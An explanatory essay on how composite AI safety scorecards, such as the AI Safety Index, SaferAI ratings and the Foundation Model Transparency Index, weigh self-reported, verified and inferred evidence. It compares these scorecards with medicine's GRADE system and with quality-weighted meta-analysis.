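# Discounting Composite AI Safety Scores by the Reliability of Their Evidence

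## What a composite safety score is and what it rests on

A composite safety score is a single number or grade that a rater computes from several measurements, called indicators, of an AI company or model. One indicator might be the quality of a company's tests for dangerous capabilities, and another might be the protection it gives to employees who report problems. Nonprofits and academic researchers publish composites so that policymakers and the public can compare developers without reading each one's technical documents. A prominent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale with a maximum of 4.3), and the French company Mistral came last with an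 F (0.33).

In Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), the news agency AFP reported this result as a ranking with Anthropic at the top. A ranking does not show that some of the underlying scores come from the companies themselves, some from outside testers and some from a rater's educated guess.

### How a rater builds one

Statisticians have long built composite scores to compare countries on things like competitiveness or sustainability. The standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It sets out ten steps, from developing a theoretical framework to presenting the results. Four tasks within those steps matter most here: choosing the indicators, scoring each one, weighting them and combining them.

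The rater's first and longest task is to decide what "safety" will mean and which observable things will represent it. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* warns builders that this stage may take up to two thirds of their time.

The rater then puts every indicator on a common scale, often 0 to 100. For a quantity *x* the usual rule is min-max scaling:

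score = 100 × (*x* − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If companies run between 2 and 10 kinds of dangerous-capability test, a company that runs 6 gets a score of 50. Many safety indicators have no natural quantity to measure, so a reviewer reads the evidence and assigns a grade directly.

Weights express how much each indicator matters. With weights *w* that add up to 1, the simplest composite is a weighted mean:

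composite = *w*₁ × score₁ + *w*₂ × score₂ + … + *w*ₙ × scoreₙ

Equal weights make this the ordinary average. An average lets a high score in one area offset a low score in another. A lab with 100 for testing and 20 for safeguards gets the same 60 as a lab with 60 for both. According to the Commission's guide, builders should decide whether they want that. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, would give the first lab about 45.

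People disagree about whether indicators should be combined into a single score. The OECD handbook describes a long dispute between "aggregators", who value a single score because they think it captures something real and attracts attention, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of indicators because they find the weights arbitrary. A composite can also hide a serious failing in one area behind good scores in others. The handbook doesn't side with either group, but it warns that soft data with large measurement errors can produce disputable conclusions however good the statistical method.

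### Companies and models

Some composites rate a model. HELM Safety, from Stanford University, tests language models on five benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring method) and averages each model's results into a single score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that people commonly read that score as a measurement of how safe the model is.

Some composite scores rate a company rather than a single model. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, described plans in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole, where earlier assessments had focused on single models. A company rating can account for things that no test of a model would reveal, such as who has the power to stop a release.

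In practice, company scores and model scores overlap. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) rates 16 companies on 30 indicators, but some of those indicators cover only each company's flagship model at the end of 2024. The Future of Life Institute's index includes results from HELM Safety, itself a composite, among its indicators.

The difference matters for reliability because evidence about a model goes out of date when a newer model replaces it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside review of a risk report by Anthropic, applies to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. A rater who used the review to score Mythos Preview would be assuming, without checking, that its findings still hold.

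### Self-report, third-party verification and inference

Self-report is evidence that the rated company produced and nobody else has checked. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, is self-report unless someone outside the company has checked its contents. The same is true of questionnaire answers. Only two of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published a whistleblowing policy. For Meta and Google DeepMind, reviewers had to rely on details the companies gave in the Institute's survey, or on related documents such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

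Third-party verification is a check of a claim, or a fresh measurement, by a body outside the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines what Anthropic wrote in August 2026 about the danger of AI systems taking over AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and much other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but it cast doubt on another part of Anthropic's account because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

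Outside verification can be partial, though. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published review. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the stated grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR remained free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but readers must take them partly on trust. Payment also complicates verification. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted that some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay the outsiders who test their models.

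When raters have no direct evidence, they infer a value from indirect signs. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers, have published no safety framework, meaning a policy for identifying and managing severe risks from their models. They still received a D- for safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute explains that their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment. It may well be sound to infer from legal requirements what a company probably does, but this inference is more informative about Chinese AI companies in general than about either of these two.

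### Random error, bias and validity

A score can go wrong in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy. Two of them fit in one line:

observed score = true value + bias + random error

Random error makes some scores too high and others too low. The researchers who rated companies on their White House commitments had two people independently score each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. The two sometimes disagreed, so the team wrote more specific criteria. Averaging independent readings also reduces random error, dividing it by the square root of the number of readings. If one reading has a typical random error of 10 points, the average of four has a typical error of 5.

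Bias pushes measurements in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. If companies describe their own safeguards 10 points too favourably, the average of four such descriptions is still 10 points too high. When a composite averages three indicators, independent random errors of 10 points partly cancel and leave a typical error of about 6, but a 10-point bias shared by all three remains 10 points.

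A company can slant a report without stating anything false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public wording was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative and less reassuring.

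Reliability is how closely one can expect a piece of evidence to track the truth, so both random error and bias lower it. Psychometrics, the study of mental tests, uses the word more narrowly, to mean consistency alone. Validity, a separate property, is whether the indicator measures safety at all. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of what it should cover.

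The Future of Life Institute, for example, gave the text of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality, but added that Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermined them. An auditor could confirm every word of the policy, and the score would still be weak evidence of whether an employee can safely speak up. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the usual checks for this kind of failure: whether the measure covers the whole concept or just the part that is easy to measure, how it compares with an outside criterion, and whether it correlates with related measures but not with unrelated ones. Here, the outside criterion might be how often employees report problems and what happens to them afterwards.

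Safety benchmarks do poorly on the last of these tests. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites work by Gringras in which results on one safety benchmark barely predicted results on another, and most of the variation came from the pairing of model and benchmark. Which model looks safer then depends largely on which benchmark the rater picked. Part of the problem may be that the benchmarks differ so much from real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the benchmarks it surveyed test a model with isolated, single exchanges, while people use these systems in long conversations and extended tasks.

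A discount is any rule that changes a score, its weight or its range because the evidence is weak. It addresses reliability, but neither a discount nor outside verification can fix an indicator that measures the wrong thing.

### An assumption of honesty, and two invented labs

The Future of Life Institute writes that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims and must assume official reports are truthful", and it calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. The assumption is defensible because most of the available evidence consists of documents that companies have released, and a rater who rejected those would have little left to grade. Trusting every company also spares the rater from deciding, with little evidence, which ones to distrust.

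But the assumption gives an unchecked claim the same standing as a checked one, so a company gains nothing on that indicator by letting outsiders check its claim, and it risks a worse score if they find a problem. The same index reports that reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct, and concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for practice.

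Two invented companies make the difficulty concrete. A rater scores each on three equally weighted indicators, from 0 to 100.

| Indicator | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | 90 (self-report) | 70 (verified) |
| Safeguard strength | 80 (self-report) | 70 (verified) |
| Whistleblower protection | 70 (inferred) | 70 (self-report) |
| Mean | 80 | 70 |

Lab A describes thorough tests and strong safeguards in its system card, but nobody outside the lab has examined either. It has disclosed nothing about whistleblower protection, so the rater has estimated a 70 from indirect signs. Lab B let an outside body check its testing and its safeguards, and both scored 70. The rater has only Lab B's own account of its whistleblower protection.

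On the plain average, Lab A leads by 10 points, but errors in the evidence could erase that lead. If Lab A's two self-reports are each 15 points too high and Lab B's single one is accurate, the labs tie at 70. If all the self-reports are too high by the same amount, that bias has to reach 30 points for the labs to tie, because Lab B's average falls too. An error in the inferred score could also close the gap by itself, since Lab A's mean would drop to 70 if its whistleblower protection were really worth 40. Random error in any of these scores would still leave Lab A the likelier leader, but would make its lead less certain.

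Someone who wants the best single guess may therefore still put Lab A first, and may argue that a lack of outside checks doesn't prove exaggeration. A regulator deciding which lab needs less supervision might prefer Lab B, since trusting a weak lab could do more harm than doubting a strong one. The right order depends on what the ranking is for and how much self-reports and inferences usually differ from the truth.

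## How AI safety scorecards treat the source of their evidence

Anyone who publishes a scorecard of real AI companies must decide how to score companies like Lab A, whose claims nobody has checked. Five raters have described their methods in enough detail to compare how they handle this. They differ first in whether they score companies' disclosures, promises, or actions. A company's own documents are excellent evidence of what it discloses and promises but much weaker evidence of what it does, so the choice of what to score largely determines how reliable the evidence is.

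### Disclosure, commitments and practice

For whistleblower protection, for example, a disclosure score depends on whether a company has published its policy, a commitment score depends on what the policy promises, and a practice score depends on whether employees can actually report problems without retaliation.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores disclosure by developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), checked 13 companies against 100 indicators, which range from the sources of training data to protections for whistleblowers. IBM got 95 points out of 100, xAI and Midjourney got 14 each, and the average was about 41. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it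 didn't. An omission like that lowers a company's score even if its conduct hasn't changed.

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scores companies' commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the 12 companies' best provision on each criterion would score 54%. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. The paper's 34% for Anthropic is for a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

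*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* also starts from promises, but looks for signs that companies have kept them. Its researchers split eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one its public documents showed it had met. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI satisfied 25 indicators (83.3%) and Apple four (13.3%), though Apple signed in July 2024 and so had at most six months to publish anything before the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of the year.

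The Future of Life Institute's index is meant mainly to measure what companies do. It sorts its indicators into six domains, and in the risk assessment domain, reviewers are supposed to judge the tests companies have run rather than their stated commitments. But other domains cover safety frameworks and information sharing, so the overall grade mixes practice with promises and disclosure.

AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, tracked what companies were doing to prevent catastrophes. Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025, so it is now mostly of historical interest. The scores below are from July 2025.

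| Scorecard | Mainly scores | Companies | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Practice | 9 | Anthropic, 2.66 of 4.3 | Mistral, 0.33 |
| Stelling and colleagues | Commitments | 12 | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Wan and colleagues | Disclosure | 13 | IBM, 95 of 100 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
| *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* | Documented follow-through | 16 | OpenAI, 83.3% | Apple, 13.3% |
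| AI Lab Watch | Practice | 7 | Anthropic, 27% | DeepSeek, 1% |

Percentages from different scorecards are not comparable. OpenAI got 83% for its White House commitments, 33% from SaferAI and 17% from AI Lab Watch. Much of that spread arises because some raters demand more than others. SaferAI's researchers describe their criteria as aspirational, while the team scoring the White House commitments gave points for meeting a minimum standard.

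### What raters accept as evidence

The White House researchers used only documents that the companies had released themselves. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly for fairness, since each company then controls its own score by deciding what to publish. They also required all evidence to be publicly verifiable, which in this study means only that anyone can look up the document, not that anyone has checked whether the company does what it describes.

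This rule excludes much of the evidence that might count against a company. The team also credited constructive steps even when a company was acting against them elsewhere. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They wanted a consistent baseline, but the errors from this approach will mostly favour the company.

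Stelling and colleagues narrowed the evidence further, to one document per company. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, had used all public material, including system cards and research papers. The team dropped that approach partly because it would have favored companies that publish a lot, and partly because system cards vary in depth even within one company. It also wanted to score standing commitments, and a research paper may describe something a company did only once. For example, in 2022 Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed list. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, a rater can't tell whether the company still does it.

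The SaferAI team concedes that taking the frameworks at face value can give too low a score to a company with strong internal practices and sparse documents, and too high a score to one that makes detailed promises and ignores them. The paper's example of poor follow-through is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The criteria also measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company could promise outside audits, score well, and then hire an auditor who lacks expertise or independence. The paper also discloses a possible conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

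The Future of Life Institute uses the widest range of sources. Its staff collected company documents, benchmark results, news reports and other organisations' assessments up to June 3, 2026. They preferred companies' own documents to secondary reporting when available, but relied on investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which included questions about its ties to outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered for every earlier edition.

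The security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, shows how much these choices can matter. A company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret, so outsiders see little. The Future of Life Institute leaves the topic out of its index because companies rarely disclose enough to assess it. The White House study includes it and gives zero where it finds no public evidence, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero on all three relevant indicators. (The abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment and the results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores in the paper.) AI Lab Watch gave preparation for extreme security 12% of the total weight, and no company scored above 5% on it, though the standard was also very demanding, requiring protection even against top-priority operations by the most capable hacking organisations. A lab with excellent but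 secret defences would therefore lose nothing in the Future of Life Institute's index, a tenth of its possible score in the White House study, and perhaps slightly more on AI Lab Watch.

A rater can also avoid company documents almost entirely by testing the models. *Toward a safer future*, published on December 1, 2026, by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, introduces an index built from four public evaluations and one of the firm's own, which tests whether a model's refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. Companies have little chance to make themselves look better in such results. But the index covers only how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and like any test of models, it doesn't cover how the company is run.

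### When effort earns points

The Foundation Model Transparency Index relies on reports that some companies wrote themselves and that the index team compiled for the others. The team asked each company to report on its own practices. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta as the seven that did so. The team compiled the reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, using AI agents to help find information and people to review what the agents found.

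Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher when they wrote their own reports and spent more time discussing them with the team. The three top scorers averaged 78 and had all written their own reports. The three lowest scorers averaged 15, and the team had compiled their reports for them. Wan and colleagues infer that scores depend considerably on the effort companies put in.

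Part of the link between writing a report and scoring higher may come from selection, because companies that disclose more readily are also more likely to fill in a long report. Writing one also doesn't guarantee a better score. OpenAI wrote its own report and the team compiled Anthropic's, yet Anthropic satisfied nearly every indicator that OpenAI did, plus others. Still, the 2024 edition gives good reason to think that the reports themselves raise scores. Every company in that edition submitted one, and the average company used it to disclose new information relevant to 16.6 of the 100 indicators. For three developers, these new disclosures accounted for about half of their points.

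The average then fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of that drop may come from the missing reports and some from changes to the scoring criteria. The team replaced many indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made the criteria for several others stricter.

None of this is a serious flaw in an index of disclosure, because the effort a company makes to publish is part of what the index is meant to measure. It is a problem when someone uses the index as an indicator in a composite safety score, because a company could then improve its apparent safety by assigning a few people to write a report.

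The Future of Life Institute directly rewards effort on a small scale, since answering its survey is one of its ten information-sharing indicators. The Institute sets no fixed weights, but if reviewers counted all ten equally, answering would add at most 0.07 points on the 4.3-point scale. That is very little, although Z.ai, which answered, finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. Companies probably benefit more from the contents of their answers, which can fill a gap under another indicator, as happened with whistleblowing policies.

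### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch rated Meta and Google DeepMind at around the same time. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, according to the figures that Stelling and colleagues quote, though the site's July 2025 scores put Google DeepMind at 21%.

Most of the difference comes from what each scorecard counts. On AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind leads Meta by about 16 points. Risk assessment, which has 27% of the weight, contributes 7.6 of those points, because Google DeepMind scored 29% on it and Meta 1%. Safety research contributes another 3.9 points, with scores of 56% and 28%. So about 70% of the lead comes from what the companies had tested and what research they had published or supported, whereas SaferAI had stopped counting system cards and research papers.

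Judged by its framework alone, Meta has some advantages over Google DeepMind. It sets out concrete threat scenarios and commits in more detail to monitoring its models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on loose phrasing such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which SaferAI marks down.

SaferAI's result is close to a tie. Averaging the four dimension scores gives Meta 21.25% and Google DeepMind 20.5%. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one from 25% to 50% would change a company's total by about 0.4 points, so two such judgements could swap the order. SaferAI acknowledges that the line between those two levels is not always sharp and that reasonable evaluators might disagree. The question is therefore why Google DeepMind's clear lead disappears when the rater looks only at promises.

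The remaining scorecards all rate Google or Google DeepMind above Meta. The Future of Life Institute gave them 2.01 and 1.32, and the White House study gave them 76.7% and 66.7%. On the transparency index, Meta came last among the six companies that have appeared in every edition, which include Google. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters borrow from one another. The Future of Life Institute took its safety-framework indicators and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and used AI Lab Watch's record of safety research for its existential safety domain. An error in the borrowed material could appear in two scorecards and be mistaken for confirmation.

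The Institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C- on safety frameworks alone. These grades don't necessarily contradict SaferAI's, since both companies had revised their frameworks by then.

Which order is more useful depends on the reader. A regulator who wants to hold companies to their promises needs to know how firm and specific those promises are. Someone worried about the next model release will care more about the tests a company runs. Neither order shows much about how far to trust the evidence behind it.

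### Which scorecards discount weak evidence

AI Lab Watch is the only one of the five scorecards with an explicit discount. Stein-Perlman weighted its criteria and categories by their importance for safety and by how much signal they gave, so a topic on which public evidence reveals little counts for less. However, the weights are the same for every company, so they would reduce the influence of capability testing for both invented labs, although only Lab A's result is unchecked. Each weight also combines importance and signal in one number, so a reader can't tell how far planning's 6% weight reflects thin evidence and how far it reflects a belief that planning matters less.

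On the scorecard's site, Stein-Perlman describes the scores and weights as largely judgement calls and adds, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". When a commenter asked why there were so many numbers, Stein-Perlman (2025) answered in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information.

The White House study discounts implicitly, giving full credit for practices that a company has documented adequately and none for those it has not documented. Lab A would keep full credit for its two self-reports and get none for whistleblower protection, which it never described. The researchers accept that some companies may be keeping their commitments without showing it, but they argue that it is fair to judge companies on public evidence because the commitments were public and prominent.

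The Future of Life Institute leaves any discount to its reviewers. Its staff highlight survey answers in the grading sheets so that reviewers can see which claims came directly from the company, but no rule requires reviewers to trust those claims less. Seven experts graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how to weigh the indicators within each one. The Institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get the overall grade. One reviewer may have halved the value of an unchecked answer while another accepted it as fact, and the published average would not show the difference.

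The Institute gives companies credit for allowing outside checks. Three of its six risk assessment indicators cover independent review of a company's evaluations, external testing before release, and bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. Unlike a discount, this credit doesn't change how much the company's own claims count toward its score. A company could therefore make up for a lack of outside review with an impressive account of its own tests, even though no outside reviewer had checked that account.

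Neither SaferAI nor the Foundation Model Transparency Index discounts a claim because of its source. SaferAI comes closest by scoring "we may consider" below "we will", since a vague promise is a poorer guide to what a company will do. Some of its criteria also reward commitments to third-party audits or evaluations. But both rules concern the wording of the company's framework, so a firm promise the company has never kept would still score well. On the transparency index, a company earns a point by disclosing enough information, whether or not an outsider has confirmed it.

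None of the five projects has a rule that lowers one company's score on an indicator because nobody has checked its claim, while leaving another company's verified score unchanged. One reason may be that such a rule needs an estimate of how far unchecked claims usually stray from the truth, and none of these projects was designed to measure that. Leaving out the rule also keeps scoring simpler. The White House team chose yes-or-no indicators partly to reduce subjectivity, and its two scorers still initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores. Judging the reliability of every claim as well would have given them more to disagree about.

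Readers who want to discount scores for unreliable evidence can try to do so themselves, and some scorecards make this much easier than others. Stelling and colleagues publish a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of 780 combinations of company and criterion. The White House researchers released a justification and references for each of their scores. An outsider could use either set to grade the evidence behind each score and recompute the totals. The Future of Life Institute publishes its grading sheets and the full survey answers, so an outsider can see which claims are unchecked. But it keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, and no fixed weights link the indicators to the domain grades. A reader who decides that a survey answer deserves only half as much trust therefore can't calculate how far the company's grade should fall.

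## How medicine grades evidence, and why quality scores failed as weights

Medical researchers have dealt for decades with the problem that Lab A and Lab B pose. A dozen studies may address one question, such as whether steroids help patients with pneumonia, and some will be much more careful than others. Reviewers usually combine the results in a meta-analysis, an average in which more precise studies count for more. To allow for careless studies, they can leave the average alone and attach a grade to it, or they can weight each study by a quality score. Grading became standard practice in medicine. Quality weights, which anyone designing a discounted safety score would probably think of first, attracted decades of criticism.

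### How GRADE works

The main grading system is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University and co-authors set out a simplified version in seven papers, starting with *Core GRADE 1* (2025).

Raters first choose which claim to grade. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the claim that a treatment has some effect from the claim that its effect is big enough to matter. To grade the second claim, raters need a threshold, the smallest difference that patients would consider important.

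Raters then give the evidence a starting level on a four-level scale: high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, start at high. Other studies of treatments start at low, because the patients who received the treatment may have differed from the rest in ways that statistics can't fully correct. From there, raters can raise the level, or lower it for any of five reasons.

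Risk of bias covers flaws in a study's design or conduct, such as letting the people who judge the outcomes know who got the drug. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says raters should not automatically lower the grade for such flaws. If flawed studies dominate the evidence, with more than roughly 55% to 65% of the weight, raters normally pool everything and lower the grade. If there is enough sound evidence, they compare the results of the sound and flawed studies. In one review of steroids for pneumonia, hospital stays shortened by 1 day in the sound trials and 4.4 days in the flawed ones, so the reviewers relied on the sound trials alone. In a review of colostrum for premature babies, the results were similar, with babies reaching full feeding 4.2 days sooner in the sound trials and 3.5 days sooner in the flawed ones, so the reviewers kept all the trials and left the grade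 as it was.

Raters also consider which way a bias would shift the results. In trials that added the drug primaquine to malaria treatment, doctors knew which patients were taking it, so they would have been quicker to blame it for symptoms. The trials still showed no increase in side effects. Since the bias could only have made the drug look worse, the reviewers did not lower the grade.

Inconsistency means that results differ between studies and nobody can explain why. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) tells raters to look at how far apart the estimates are, how much their ranges overlap, and whether they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

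Indirectness means that the evidence answers a slightly different question from the one being asked. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of antibody treatments that reduced COVID-19 deaths in trials from 2020 and 2021. Laboratory tests later showed that the antibodies neutralised the omicron variants much less well, and a World Health Organization panel concluded that the earlier trials had become very indirect evidence. Similarly, a review of an AI model goes out of date when the company releases a new model.

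Imprecision means that the confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies, is wide enough to cross the threshold.

Publication bias arises when researchers or sponsors leave unfavourable studies unpublished. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues cite 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor reading the journals would therefore have seen 48 positive results out of 51 (94%), when the true figure was 38 out of 74 (51%).

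Raters can also raise the grade of a well-conducted non-randomised study if the effect is large, since hidden differences between patients are unlikely to explain it. A doubling or halving of the risk can add one level, and a fivefold change can add two. Babies who slept on their fronts had more than four times the odds of sudden infant death, so that evidence would rise from low to moderate.

For example, take a review of trials in which steroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 pneumonia patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. Suppose the raters' only concern is imprecision.

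| Claim | Does the interval cross the threshold? | Grade | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids prevent some deaths | No | High | "reduce deaths" |
| They prevent at least 5 per 1,000 | No | High | "have an important benefit" |
| They prevent at least 10 per 1,000 | Yes | Moderate | "likely have an important benefit" |

A wider interval can reduce the evidence's rating by two levels. In a review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the best estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues would rate this evidence as low and write only that the lower dose "may" have an important benefit.

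### Why the grade stays separate from the estimate

The estimate of 29 deaths stays the same in every row of the table. GRADE raters never multiply an effect by its certainty. The summary tables that *Core GRADE 6* (2025) recommends give the size of each effect and its certainty separately, with a plain-language statement. When raters change an estimate, as with the hospital stays, they do it by choosing better studies.

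Multiplying a treatment's effect by a score for the quality of its evidence would lose information that doctors need. If a rater halved the effect of any treatment with weak evidence, one that seemed to prevent 40 deaths per 1,000 would look the same as one with strong evidence that it prevented 20. The first might deserve a large new trial, while the second might be ready for routine use.

Certainty matters most later, when a panel turns the evidence into advice. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) says panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, and conditional ones when it is low, except in special circumstances. *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, MAGICapp's guide for users of its guideline software, describes five exceptions, all situations where the panel would have little regret if it turned out to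 be wrong. The COVID-19 panel, for instance, recommended strongly against the antibodies even though its evidence about the new variants was very indirect.

### How consistently raters apply it

GRADE leaves a lot to judgement, and two careful teams can reach different grades from the same studies. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues acknowledge several sources of disagreement. Studies have found low agreement between people using RoB 2, a leading tool for judging bias in trials. Teams also differ on how many serious flaws make a study unreliable. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues cite three reviews that set the threshold at one, two and three. They consider one or two reasonable and three questionable, but they can't settle the matter because nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

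Some reviewers write their own rules for lowering a grade. *Does resistance training alone or in combination with aerobic training improve vascular function indices in adults with type 2 diabetes?* lowered the grade by one level for clear imprecision, such as an interval that included the possibility of no effect. Under that rule, the vasculitis evidence would be rated moderate instead of low, and the wording would change from "may" to "likely".

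The system's developers also let overall impressions override the steps. In Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of questions and answers, a reviewer describes a single small trial for which GRADE seemed to give too high a grade. *Core GRADE* answers that if a rater's intuition disagrees with the grade, the grade must be wrong, because ratings should reflect the raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts", and it suggests several ways to reach a lower one. This may well produce better grades, but it also lets a rater choose a grade first and find the reasons afterwards.

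GRADE does require raters to state their reasons, so a reader who disagrees with a grade can see which step to dispute. This is much harder with a single quality score.

### Twenty-five ways to score the same trials

Weighting studies by quality would be straightforward if reviewers could measure quality with one number. In 1999 Peter Jüni and other researchers checked how much the pooled result of a set of trials depended on the choice of quality scale. They took 17 trials that compared two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery, and scored each trial on 25 published scales. For each scale, they pooled the results of the trials that scored as high quality.

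The estimated relative risk ranged from 0.63 to 0.90, depending on which scale the reviewer used. At one extreme, the newer low-molecular-weight heparin prevented 37% of the clots that occurred with standard heparin, and at the other it prevented 10%. On six scales, the newer drug had no clear advantage in the trials rated good but did better in those rated poor, so a reviewer might have blamed its apparent benefit on bad research. On seven scales, the pattern was reversed. On the other 12, trials rated good and poor gave similar results.

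The team also looked at three specific flaws. Trials exaggerated the benefit by 35% on average when the people assessing outcomes knew who had received which drug. The other two flaws, which concerned how trials assigned patients and how they handled dropouts, showed no significant link to the results, and neither did total quality scores. The 35% figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1% to 57%. With three flaws tested, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time, assuming the tests were independent. The study is therefore better evidence against total scores than for the exact size of this bias.

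The scales disagree partly because they measure different things. In *Assessing the quality of controlled clinical trials*, Jüni, Altman and Egger (2001) point out that many scales include items with little connection to bias, such as how the data are presented. A quality score is itself a composite, so good marks on other items can hide a serious flaw. Two flaws can also push results in opposite directions and cancel out in the total.

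Scales also tend to count good reporting as good research. Only one of 122 trials of a common type of antidepressant specified how the researchers randomised their patients. A reviewer who assumes the worst about the other 121 will mark down some sound trials, but one who grades the write-up will give full credit to a biased trial with a thorough report. Raters of AI companies face the same choice when a system card leaves out how the company ran a test.

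### Weighting reduces bias without removing it

Quality scores would make poor weights even if the scale were perfect. Jüni and colleagues explain that giving a biased study less weight reduces the bias it adds to the average but doesn't remove it. Quality weighting also treats poor methods like a shortage of data, so a trial that scores 40 out of 100 counts as much as a trial with half the data that scores 80. But poor methods can cause bias, while having less data increases random error.

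In *Assessing the quality of reports of randomised trials*, Moher, Cook and colleagues (1999) analysed 127 trials from 11 meta-analyses. Pooling all the trials in the usual way gave a 39% reduction in the odds of a bad outcome. The high-quality trials alone gave 29% and the low-quality ones 52%. Weighting every trial by its quality gave 35%. If the high-quality trials were right, weighting removed only four of the ten percentage points of exaggeration.

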